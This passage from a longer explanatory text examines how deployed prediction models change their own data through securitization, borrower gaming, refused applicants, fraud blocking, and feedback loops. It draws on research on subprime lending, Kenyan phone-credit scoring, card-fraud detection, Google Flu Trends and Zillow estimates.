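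Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice known as securitization, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors see the credit score and the interest rate but not the loan officer's impression of the borrower, so they pay the same for loans to a good and a bad borrower with identical files. The lender therefore gains nothing by turning the bad borrower away. Investors anticipate this and pay less for loans with doubtful files, and lenders stop collecting soft information about those borrowers.

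Dropping interviews can make a default model wrong even when the applicants stay the same. Suppose 100 applicants have the same middling score, but 80 have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 40% risk. If a loan officer interviews them all and rejects the risky 20, the expected default rate is 5%. If the lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100, the rate rises to 12%, but a model fitted to the older loans still predicts 5%.

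Rajan and colleagues fitted such a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to forecast defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006. It underestimated defaults in every year. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's forecasts were on average 7.8 percentage points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, where soft information matters most. The average credit score in this market rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so someone who watched only the scores would have expected defaults to fall.

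House prices fell towards the end of this period, which is the obvious alternative explanation. Rajan and colleagues tried to rule it out in several ways.

They point out that the model's errors began before house prices fell. A national house price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so prices rose during the first two years of loans made in 2004 or earlier, yet the model still underestimated defaults on those loans.

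They also compared loans with documented borrower income and assets to loans without this documentation. Soft information should matter more for the undocumented loans. Lenders made both kinds in much the same places. When the researchers listed the postal districts with the most loans of each kind, about 82% appeared on both lists. From 2003 onwards, the forecasts were clearly worse for the undocumented loans. This comparison assumes that a weakening economy hurts both groups equally, which is open to doubt because people who cannot document their income may well have less secure incomes.

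As a placebo test, the researchers fitted the model to the earliest undocumented loans and used it to forecast defaults on those from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still low. The average error was about zero. The test is stronger because the two-year window for the 2000 loans includes the American recession of 2001, though that recession was mild and house prices were rising.

Finally, they gave the model the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known when making the loan.

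| Loans made in | Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 loans | Model refitted on all earlier loans | Refitted model with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The table shows by how many percentage points the model underestimated defaults. Retraining on newer loans removed less than half of the error, even though it used two-year outcomes that a real lender would not yet have known. House prices accounted for roughly half of what was left. Rajan and colleagues attribute the remainder to lenders, but it also includes the effects of every other way the economy got worse. The retraining data included very few loans whose houses lost value, so the refitted model may have underestimated the effect of falling prices.

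Another possible explanation is that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. In that case, interest rates at a given score should have spread out, with riskier borrowers paying more. Instead, the spread narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for those above. That fits a loss of information better than a greater appetite for risk.

Rajan, Seru and Vig measured securitization year by year for the whole market, not for each lender, a weakness they could not fix. Anything else that grew steadily between 1997 and 2006 would also fit the pattern. In the published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), they state the incentive more sharply. Lenders had reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggested a worse borrower.

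Whether this counts as self-induced drift depends on whose model we mean. Investors priced loans with models that used only hard information, and lenders responded by neglecting other information, so the drift in the investors' models was largely self-induced. A small bank that kept its own loans did not cause this, so for its model a worsening market was exogenous. The growth of securitization also had outside causes. Rajan and colleagues mention that the US Treasury issued no new 30-year bonds between August 2001 and February 2006, while investors' demand for securitized loans surged.

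### Borrowers who learn the rule

Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores, though Rajan and colleagues doubted this for mortgages. A score inflated for an application should drop soon afterwards, and in a separate data set such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, where the default model had done better.

Lenders that score people by their phone use have more reason to worry about manipulation. Their apps turn records of calls, texts and other activity into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind in 2018. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a news report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

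They tested gaming directly with an app they gave to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards that depended on how it classified the user. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the user had a high income. The researchers knew users' true characteristics from a survey at enrolment.

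The experiment began with weeks in which behaviour earned nothing extra, which showed how people normally used their phones. The researchers then paid for single behaviours at randomly chosen rates, such as 3 shillings per text sent, to find out how easily people could change each one. Texting responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. In their model, a person shifts a behaviour by

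shift = weight in the rule ÷ cost of changing the behaviour.

The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because high earners sent fewer. The estimated cost for texts was 0.035, so a typical user would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week. Users who saw the rule sent about 17 fewer, but the standard error was 11, so the data are compatible with a much smaller response.

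If everyone shifted by the same amount, the lender could correct for it by moving the cut-off, as in the simulated credit market described earlier. In Nairobi, however, the researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. A low text count therefore reflected both high income and skill at gaming, and the app could not separate the two.

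For the last stage, the researchers built a second rule that accounts for gaming by choosing the weights that fit best after people have responded to them. This usually means smaller weights on behaviours that are easy to change. In predicting income, the second rule cut the deduction per text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, dropped incoming texts and added evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the two rules and to either a secret or a disclosed version. Users with the disclosed version saw the formula and a calculator to try out different behaviour.

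| Rule and condition | Typical error in weekly payment, all targets |
|---|---|
| Standard rule, secret | $3.78 |
| Standard rule, disclosed | $4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant rule, disclosed | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The gaming-resistant rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. For the income target alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the gaming-resistant rule's advantage depends on pooling all the targets.

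Keeping the rule secret worked quite well over these few weeks. The secret standard rule's error was close to its $3.66 error on behaviour in the weeks without incentives. People who tried to look rich without knowing the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which lowered their scores. A commercial lender should not expect this to last, because real borrowers talk to each other and some own 30 SIM cards. The study, by contrast, made sure that nobody faced the secret version of a target after seeing the disclosed one.

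The usual response to gaming is to retrain. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the study's earlier version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated what happens when people can change some behaviours very easily. A rule fitted to honest behaviour had a squared error of 0.27 before gaming and 3,961 after it. Retraining once reduced the error to 626, twice to 8.4 and a hundred times to 2.1. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of 1.9 from the start. Retraining eventually achieved nearly as low an error, but the errors in the first year or two would have ruined a lender.

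A lender that wants to anticipate gaming has to know how hard each behaviour is to change, but few lenders will pay customers to send texts to find out. Asking people is cheaper but much less precise. In the study's 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues compare the experiment with a survey of hypothetical questions. The estimated cost of changing outgoing calls was about 14 times that of outgoing texts in the experiment, but about 1.4 times in the survey. A rule built on the survey answers would still have captured about four fifths of the predicted improvement for income under disclosure, but none for intelligence.

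This experiment measured how gaming makes predictions less accurate, but it involved no loans or defaults, and the rewards were a few dollars a week. A mortgage applicant has far more to gain from gaming a score, and may also find it far harder.

### Applicants who leave no outcome

Selective labels distort a lender's data even if its borrowers and staff behave as before. Suppose a model correctly ranks applicants by risk into three bands of 1,000, and 2% of the safest band would default, 8% of the middle band and 30% of the riskiest. If the lender accepts everyone, 400 people default and 2,600 repay.

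The AUC is the share of defaulter–repayer pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. Each of the 300 defaulters in the riskiest band is ranked as riskier than the 1,900 repayers in the other two bands and ties with the 700 in the same band, which gives 300 × (1,900 + 350) = 675,000 correctly ranked pairs. The 80 defaulters in the middle band add 80 × (980 + 460) = 115,200, and the 20 in the safest band add 20 × 490 = 9,800. The total is 800,000 out of 400 × 2,600 = 1,040,000 pairs, so the AUC is 0.77.

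Now the lender uses the model and refuses the riskiest band. Only 100 defaulters and 1,900 repayers remain on its books, and the AUC is 125,000 ÷ 190,000 = 0.66. This is lower than the 0.77 from the model's development because the lender has removed the people who were easiest to tell apart from the rest, but anyone who compares the two figures will suspect that the model has decayed.

| Situation | Default rate, safest band | Default rate, middle band | Default rate, riskiest band | Default rate in the books | AUC in the books |
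|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepted | 2% | 8% | 30% | 13.3% | 0.77 |
| Riskiest band refused | 2% | 8% | not recorded | 5.0% | 0.66 |
| Riskiest band refused, and a recession raises every risk by half | 3% | 12% | not recorded | 7.5% | 0.66 |

When a lender stops approving applicants in the riskiest score band, the AUC falls but the default rate within each remaining band doesn't change. A recession raises the default rate within each band and barely affects the AUC. A lender can tell these two events apart by tracking both the AUC and the default rate within each band. If it tracks only the AUC, it will raise an alarm about its own refusals and miss the recession.

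The missing outcomes do more harm when the lender retrains. Suppose the model put applicants in the riskiest band because their credit reports showed a past default. The lender refused them all, so nobody in the new training data has a past default, and the retrained model can't learn how one affects risk. If the fitting method penalizes large weights, as is common, it will give past default a weight of zero. The retrained model then accepts these applicants, 30% of them default, and the lender suddenly takes heavy losses in a market that seemed stable.

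### Guessing the missing outcomes, or paying for them

Credit analysts use a family of methods, called reject inference, to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest is to fit a model to the accepted applicants and extend it to the refused ones. In the example, the lender knows the default rates of 2% and 8% and has to estimate the rate for the next band, assuming the bands are evenly spaced. If risk rises in a straight line, the answer is 14%. If the log-odds of default rise in a straight line, as logistic regression assumes, it is 27%. Both curves fit the accepted applicants' default rates exactly. The logistic estimate is close to the true 30%, but the lender has no reason to prefer it based on its own data.

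Analysts sometimes make their guess about refused applicants more cautious by assuming that these applicants default, say, twice as often as accepted ones with similar scores. The analyst chooses that ratio, and the retrained model will reproduce it.

Reweighting relies less on guesswork. If the lender accepted only a quarter of a certain type of applicant, it counts each accepted one four times. This cannot help with applicants below a strict cut-off, because none were accepted, as with areas that the police never patrol. And if loan officers turned people down for reasons they never recorded, the accepted quarter differs from the rest in ways that reweighting cannot correct, as in the mortgage case.

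Some lenders buy credit bureau data to see how the people they refused fared with other lenders. These are real outcomes, but they come from loans of a different size and interest rate, and the data still leave out people whom every lender refused.

The lender could instead lend to some of these people. Suppose it accepts a random 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the riskiest band, earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default. It should expect 30 defaults and a net loss of $11,000, about 8% of the $130,000 profit it makes on the two bands it normally accepts. This would give it an estimate of the riskiest band's default rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to reject the guess of 14% but not to choose between 27% and 30%. If the lender counts each test loan ten times, its AUC should also return to about 0.77.

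The test also harms borrowers. Thirty people end up with a default on their credit report because of a loan that the lender expected to go badly. Smaller test loans would limit the damage on both sides, but they are easier to repay, so the results would understate the risk of full-sized loans. The lender can also restrict the test to applicants just below the cut-off, who are cheaper to accept, but it would then learn nothing about applicants with lower scores.

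Randomly accepting applicants supplies the missing outcomes, but the model can still influence those outcomes through the interest rate. If the lender charges its test borrowers the surcharge that the model recommends, their 30% default rate includes any defaults the surcharge caused. Excluding that effect requires a proper holdout, in which the model does not set the rates.

### Which effects stand out from a recession

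Of the three effects, refusals are the easiest to separate from a recession, because the lender makes them and can keep a list. If it refused people purely by score, changes in default rates within each score band show the economy's effect. This method fails once staff override the score or stop looking for warning signs that the file doesn't record, because the lender's own behaviour then also changes default rates within bands. This happened in the subprime market, where Rajan and colleagues needed a placebo period, two kinds of loan and future house prices to attribute even part of the change to lenders.

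Gaming is partly detectable. It should affect features that carry a large weight and are easy to change, making them less useful for predicting default, while features that are hard to change keep their value. A sudden change soon after the rule leaks out would strengthen the case for gaming. But hard times also affect the features that are easy to change. People who lose their jobs may send fewer paid texts or use more of their credit limit without any thought of their score. A lender would need to know in advance which features are easy to manipulate, and the Nairobi survey suggests that asking people gives only a rough idea.

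The effect of price is the hardest to detect in ordinary records, and it may matter most, since the lender can undo it by changing its rates. In the first lending example, the surcharge raised the default rate of the riskier half from 10% to 14%, while the safer half stayed at 5%. If recessions always raised both rates in proportion, one that took the riskier half to 14% would have taken the safer half to 7%, so the lender could blame the surcharge. But recessions hit some trades much harder than others, and the records would look the same if the riskier half worked mostly in construction and building stopped.

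## Fraud detection: adapting opponents and outcomes that blocking hides

Like lenders, payment firms refuse people because of a score and never see how the refused cases would have turned out. Their position is harder than a lender's in two ways. Fraud is rare, about one payment in a thousand according to *How we built it*, an engineering post from about 2023 by the online payments company Stripe. And many of the people refused are criminals who will try again, so they have more reason than loan applicants to find out what the model catches.

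### How a fraud system gets its labels

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. The system first runs automatic checks on each payment, such as whether the PIN is correct, then applies a few fixed rules that block obvious fraud. It authorizes payments that pass both. A statistical model then scores each authorized payment, partly by comparing it with the cardholder's usual purchases, and the highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators phone those cardholders, record each payment as fraudulent or genuine, and block the card if they find fraud.

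The investigators' verdicts arrive within a day but cover very few cards. Most other frauds come to light only when cardholders read their statements and dispute a payment, which can take weeks. The dispute leads to a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. After a set period, the firm records every undisputed payment as genuine, including any fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed.

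The model therefore influences its own training data. It ranks the cards that investigators check, and their verdicts train the next version. If it ranks some kind of fraud low, investigators don't check it promptly, and it enters the data late or with the wrong label. Fraud is also overrepresented among the checked cases. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, point out that if half the alerts are correct, half the checked cases are fraud, although fraud makes up well under 1% of payments.

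Stripe's Radar goes further and blocks risky payments before they go through. Nobody phones the customer, so the payments the model scored highest have no outcome. Treating them all as fraud would mislabel many genuine payments. Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, or about 1,000 in every million. If fraudsters attempt about 1,000 payments in the same million, roughly half of the blocked payments would be genuine even if Radar caught every fraud.

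### Alert feedback on 76 million payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to use the two kinds of label on 21.8 million European online card payments from 2013 and 54.8 million from 2014 and 2015. They replayed the payments day by day. Each model ranked the day's payments, simulated investigators checked 100 cards, and the remaining labels arrived a week later. All the models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so they differed mainly in the labels they learned from.

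| Labels used for training (2014–2015 data) | Share of alerts that were frauds | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 0.87 |
| Every label on time, which is impossible in practice | 63% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and late labels, pooled in one model | 61% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 0.94 |

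The model that learned only from verdicts was the worst at ranking all payments, but it raised better alerts than the model that received every label on time. Its training cases resembled the suspicious payments it had to sort, whereas the other model learned mostly from ordinary purchases. A firm that compared the two by AUC, which measures ranking across all payments, would choose the model that was worse at raising alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) keeps the two separate models and calls the one trained on verdicts very important for coping with drift.

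The data did drift. In a second run, where labels arrived after 15 days, the researchers compared a model they updated daily on those labels with one they never updated. In 2013, an average of 24 of the 100 cards checked each day were fraudulent with the updated model and 20 with the frozen one. In 2014–2015, the averages were 24 and 23. The two-model design averaged 38 in both periods, so in these tests using the verdicts well mattered more than updating daily.

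The share of alerts that are correct can also change with the number of fraudulent cards, even if fraud looks the same. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of that day's 50 fraudulent cards, only 40% of the alerts are correct, although the model has found 80% of the fraudulent cards. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of fraudulent cards when comparing systems on past data.

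The replay cannot show why fraud changed. Fraudsters in 2014 could not react to models that the researchers ran later on stored data. If fraudsters were adapting, it was to whatever the industrial partner had in place, and the researchers did not try to separate any such adaptation from changes that would have happened anyway.

### An opponent who weighs gain against cost

Ordinary methods for handling drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, made this objection and proposed to treat the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, the party who produces the bad cases. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. The adversary gains when a bad case passes as a good one but pays a cost to alter it. He alters a case only if

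cost of the cheapest sufficient change < gain from getting the case through.

Suppose a fraudster earns $200 if a payment goes through and nothing if the firm blocks it. He will change the payment to get it through if the change costs him $50 in effort and lost value, but not if it costs $300. In the second case, that kind of fraud will either keep scoring high or stop. Fraudulent payments that score just above the blocking cut-off usually need the smallest change, so fraudsters should adapt those first, and they may never adapt the ones with the highest scores.

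Dalvi and colleagues simulated one round of this game with spam filters, using messages from a linguistics mailing list that included 481 spam emails. A standard filter missed 94 of them. After simulated spammers responded optimally to that filter, it missed 408 to 481, depending on what the researchers allowed them to change. A filter designed to anticipate the response missed 93 to 164.

The researchers also simulated ordinary drift by applying filters trained on the mailing list to a different collection of email, and the filters performed only slightly worse. In this small test, an opponent who adapted to the filter hurt performance far more than a change in the email did. But the simulated spammers knew the filter's inner workings and all the costs, whereas real fraudsters mostly learn whether a payment went through, so they would probably adapt more slowly and less precisely.

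When the spammers and the filter kept taking turns, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers exploited a signal, it stopped being useful and the filter gave it less weight. The spammers then dropped it, and the filter began relying on it again. Repeated risk minimization can cycle in the same way. Accuracy that rises and falls in step with an operator's own releases is therefore a sign of self-induced drift, since outside events would not be expected to follow the release schedule.

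### Three causes of a falling detection rate

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, who worked at Stripe, described a fraud model the company trained at the end of 2013 and another it trained a year later with the same features, method and amount of data. The second model did much worse, both in testing and in use. Manapat attributed the drop to the first model, which had blocked payments all year and so altered the data on which Stripe trained and tested the second. He accepted that fraudsters change their behaviour but said this was not the reason for so large a drop. He gave no figures to support this diagnosis.

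The detection rate is the share of all fraud attempts that the model scores above its blocking cut-off. It can fall because new kinds of fraud arrive from outside or because fraudsters move away from what the model catches. It can also appear to fall when it hasn't, because blocking removes caught fraud from the records. In the following invented example, fraudsters initially make 1,000 attempts a month.

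| Situation | Attempts scoring above the cut-off | Attempts scoring below it | True detection rate | Frauds in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores payments but blocks none | 800 | 200 | 80% | 1,000 |
| Blocking starts and nobody reacts | 800 | 200 | 80% | 200 |
| New kind of fraud arrives from outside | 800 | 600 | 57% | 600 |
| Fraudsters move away from what the model catches | 570 | 430 | 57% | 430 |

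Blocking leaves the clearest trace, as refusals do in lending, because the firm can keep a list of the payments it blocked. Once blocking starts, every recorded fraud is one that the model missed. If the firm trains a new model and tests it on the 200 frauds that got through, the new model may recognize only 60, and its detection rate will appear to be 30%. The drop in measured detection begins the day blocking begins, even though fraudsters have not changed.

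**New fraud from outside** adds attempts while the existing ones continue. The model still catches the old kinds as often as before, so the number of high-scoring attempts stays at 800, and the misses concentrate in kinds of payment that the model never scored high. The start date is unrelated to the firm's releases. Manapat describes how criminals copy card numbers in bulk, as in a breach at the US retailer Target, and sell them to smaller-scale thieves. A new batch could increase fraud at many payment firms at once, whatever models they use.

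**Adaptation** moves fraud attempts from above the cut-off to below it. In the table, 230 attempts leave the high-scoring group, and the same number appear among the misses. The decline is concentrated where the model used to score high, particularly near the cut-off, where fraudsters need to change least. It should start some time after a new release or a stricter cut-off, once fraudsters notice. If some fraudsters give up or go to another firm, the low-scoring group will gain fewer attempts than the high-scoring group loses.

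The detection rate is 57% in both of the last two rows, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. The number of high-scoring attempts differs between them, but it is not conclusive, because it would also fall if one batch of stolen cards ran out in the same month that a new scheme arrived.

A wave of fraud that hits every firm at once may still be a reaction to some firm's model. According to Stripe's engineering post, fraud moved over almost seven years from mostly stolen-card purchases to a growing mix that includes card testing, in which criminals make many small charges to see which stolen cards still work. The post does not give a cause for the change. As in the subprime market, the change could be exogenous for a small firm and partly self-induced for the large ones.

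### Letting a random share of suspect payments through

To count high-scoring frauds, the firm has to let some of them happen. Manapat's simplest scheme lets through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Each released payment then stands for 20 payments, itself and 19 blocked ones. In general, a payment released with probability p gets a weight of 1/p, and a payment that the firm would have allowed anyway gets a weight of 1.

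Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the cut-off, and the firm releases 5,000 of them. Of those released, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each counts for 20 payments, which implies 80,000 frauds above the cut-off. Another 10,000 frauds score below it, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the firm would count 4,000 of 14,000 and conclude that the model catches 29%.

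The firm uses the same weights to train and test new models. Because the weighted log represents all the payments, the firm can evaluate any number of candidate models or cut-offs without deploying them. It can also score this year's weighted payments with last year's model. If that model performs as well as it did a year ago, an apparent decline came from the missing records.

Releasing some suspect payments lets through fraud that the firm could have stopped. In the example with 1,000 attempts a month, suppose the model also scores 200 genuine payments above the cut-off, which brings the suspect payments to 1,000. The firm releases about 50 of these, about 40 of them fraudulent. At $100 each, the frauds cost $4,000 a month. The other ten or so are genuine purchases that the firm would otherwise have refused. A chargeback takes the money from the merchant, so merchants bear the loss unless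 the firm reimburses them.

Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for such losses. He recommends spending it where the model is least certain. The firm might release 30% of payments that score 55, 20% of those that score 65, and almost none that score 100. Releases near the cut-off are also useful for studying adaptation, if fraudsters whose payments score there are the first to change their behaviour.

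Small samples make the estimates noisy. If 800 high-scoring frauds each have a 5% chance of release, the number released will typically be about 6 above or below 40, so the weighted estimate will be off by about 120. That changes the detection rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points, but an error of 120 in each month's estimate could easily hide a drop from 800 frauds to 570. The firm can reduce the error by using the total number of suspect payments, which it knows exactly. Multiplying the 1,000 suspects by the share of frauds among the released ones gives an estimate that is typically off by about 55, which makes the drop fairly easy to see within a month.

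Very large weights cause a worse problem. Manapat showed that Stripe's first estimates, which covered the previous 90 days, jumped dramatically. If the firm releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment carries a weight of 10,000. In the example, 90 days contain 3,000 frauds, of which the model catches 2,400. One released fraud with that weight would raise the estimated detection rate from 80% to 95%, and the estimate would drop back when the payment left the 90-day window. Both changes would look like sudden drift on a chart.

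The calculation also requires independent cases, but a fraudster whose card fails may try again ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block a whole payment session together.

Weights of this kind work only if the firm knows each payment's chance of being released. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reweighted their investigators' verdicts by estimating each payment's chance of receiving one. The share of correct alerts fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–2015 data, and from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data. The model had picked the riskiest payments for investigation, so the correction gave the least weight to the most likely frauds, which mattered most. The same correction worked when they instead drew recent labels at random from payments above €500.

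In their 2015 paper, they ruled out asking investigators to check uninteresting payments just to learn from them, because no firm would accept it. Stripe's scheme instead lets through some payments that would otherwise be blocked. This takes none of the investigators' time, because cardholders eventually show whether a payment was fraudulent by disputing it or not.

Manapat's description of the weighted data as an estimate of the payments the firm would see if it blocked nothing holds only if fraudsters have not adapted to the model. Once they adapt, the released payments show the outcomes of frauds attempted by criminals who expected the firm to block most frauds. Weighting cannot restore the attempts they abandoned or redesigned because of the model, since those are not in the sample. Random release removes the distortion that blocking causes in the records, and the count of high-scoring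 frauds over time can then reveal adaptation, but the released payments still reflect the model's influence on fraudsters.

### How much adaptation anyone has measured

Published work on fraud and similar problems mostly assumes that opponents adapt. Dalvi and colleagues calculated how their spammers would respond. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) knew of no public dataset with known self-induced drift, so they also simulated it in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*.

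They adapted the simulated credit market of Perdomo and colleagues so that borrowers' features moved a little further in each of ten rounds. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.2% for a model that they never retrained, but stayed at 71.4% for a retrained model. They also trained a pair of competing neural networks, on data from before and after the first shift, to translate later cases back into their original form. With this translation, the old model reached 67.5% in the tenth round. The gain was smaller and much less reliable when they retrained the deployed model in every round, because each retraining changed the direction of the drift.

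In a second simulation, which imitated spam, only the spammers reacted. The researchers retrained the deployed model every three rounds, and the old model's accuracy rose and fell as they did so. Makowski and colleagues conclude that retraining works if the operator gets the outcome of every case, and that retraining less often may slow the decline if not. A firm that blocks payments doesn't see every outcome, so the second conclusion applies to it. However, the simulations did not test that conclusion, because the retrained model had every label.

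Neither Dal Pozzolo and colleagues nor Manapat published a separate measurement of adaptation on real payment data. A causal test for self-induced drift failed on card-fraud data. This evidence is weaker than that from the Nairobi phone experiment, which measured gaming directly.

According to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*, Stripe says that a new model raised its detection of card testing at its largest customers from 59% to 97%, and that such attacks fell by 80% on Stripe while they increased across the industry. A fall at one firm during a general rise suggests that attackers reacted to that firm's model. But some of the attackers who left Stripe presumably went to its competitors. If so, Stripe's new model caused part of the industry's increase, and that increase overstates how much attacks would have risen without the model.

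## Natural comparisons: launches, cut-offs and outside shocks

Stripe claims that attacks fell on its own network while they rose elsewhere. This is a natural comparison, made without a planned experiment, between payments that went through the new model and payments from the same months that did not. An operator can find similar comparisons when it launches a model or releases a new version, at the cut-off that turns a score into a decision, and when an outside event happens on a known date. Each comparison depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

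### Before and after a launch

The simplest method compares outcomes before and after a launch. The lender in the first example saw defaults rise from 75 to 95 per thousand, and would attribute the extra 20 to the model. That is correct only if the rate would have stayed at 75 without the model. With a longer history, the lender could subtract an existing trend, such as a rise of one default per thousand each month, but could not separate the model's effect from that of a recession that began in the month of the launch.

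A staggered rollout gives the lender a better baseline to subtract. Suppose it launches the model in region A in January and keeps region B on the old scorecard until the following year. Defaults rise from 75 to 95 per thousand in A and from 70 to 82 in B. The rise of 12 in B is an estimate of the economy's effect, and the remaining 8 in A is an estimate of the model's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

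The comparison assumes that defaults in the two regions would have risen by the same amount without the model. The lender can check whether they moved together in earlier years, though that doesn't prove they would have done so this year. If the lender launched the model in A first because it expected trouble there, A would have done worse anyway. And if applicants refused in A borrow in B instead, they raise B's defaults, and the lender wrongly attributes the increase to the economy.

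Launching a model in different regions at different times gives stronger evidence than a single launch. If regions get the model in January, May and September, and defaults jump in each region soon after its own launch, a single recession is a poor explanation. After the September launch, no region without the model is left for comparison.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends (GFT) used the volume of certain web searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes from surveillance reports, usually about two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined why GFT failed.

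The developers of Google Flu Trends (GFT) searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, which made chance matches likely. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Google updated the model that year and then ran it with few changes until October 2013.

The new version of GFT overshot the CDC figure by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, it was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Its mean absolute error was 0.486, against 0.311 for a simple projection from old CDC data and the time of year. Combining GFT with the old CDC data reduced the error to 0.232. GFT's error in one week also predicted its error in the next, so regular recalibration would have removed much of the error. Recalibration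 was safe here because GFT's estimates were unlikely to have much effect on how many people saw a doctor.

These measurements are reliable because the CDC's figures did not depend on GFT, but the explanation for the errors is less certain. Many people blamed press coverage that frightened healthy people into searching for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but doubt that a scare in one season could explain two years of overestimates. They think changes to Google's search service were the more likely cause.

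"The Parable of Google Flu" gives two kinds of evidence that changes to Google's search service may have contributed to errors in Google Flu Trends (GFT). First, Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Second, the searches that rose and fell with GFT's errors included searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, which the two changes would encourage.

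The explanation fits well, but it remains an inference. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, and the public tool that the researchers used covered only national data, whereas GFT's developers had used regional data. Dates alone could not identify the cause either, because Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012. Google, which alone had the records, could have tested the explanation by comparing searches by users who saw the suggestions with searches in the same weeks by users who did not yet see them.

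GFT also shows how easily the two kinds of drift get confused. Google presumably changed its search engine for users and advertisers, and would have done so without GFT, so the resulting drift was exogenous to the flu model even though the same company caused it. Lazer and colleagues describe search behaviour as partly "endogenously cultivated by the service provider", which can make this drift sound self-induced. Drift would have been self-induced if GFT's own alarming estimates had led people to search for flu, which the researchers did not measure.

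### Zillow's algorithm updates

The release of a new model version can be more informative than a launch, because the predictions change overnight for cases that are otherwise the same. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used three such releases at Zillow, a US property website that publishes estimated values, called Zestimates, for 104 million homes.

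The researchers collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They needed the estimates that people saw at the time, and the history graph on Zillow's pages shows past values recalculated with the current algorithm. These recalculations helped to date the algorithm updates. The graphs changed for most homes in April and October 2019, and Zillow announced another update in June.

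Suppose an update raises the estimate for every home with a garage by 3%. Sellers are unlikely to have started valuing those homes 3% more in the same fortnight. If their asking prices then rise relative to other homes, the estimate is the probable cause. Fu and colleagues applied this reasoning to a long list of home characteristics using instrumental variables. This technique uses only the part of the change in the estimates that the updates explain.

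They found that a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the seller's asking price by 0.73%. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest, the figure was 0.58%. Buyers responded less, with a 1% higher estimate raising the sale price by 0.08% for a given asking price. This result comes from only 1,059 sales and is fragile. Without the June update, it falls to 0.054% with a standard error of 0.068, which is compatible with no effect.

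Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to revise its estimates, completing the feedback loop. This also makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Part of that difference arises because estimates for homes on the market take account of asking prices that were themselves influenced by earlier estimates.

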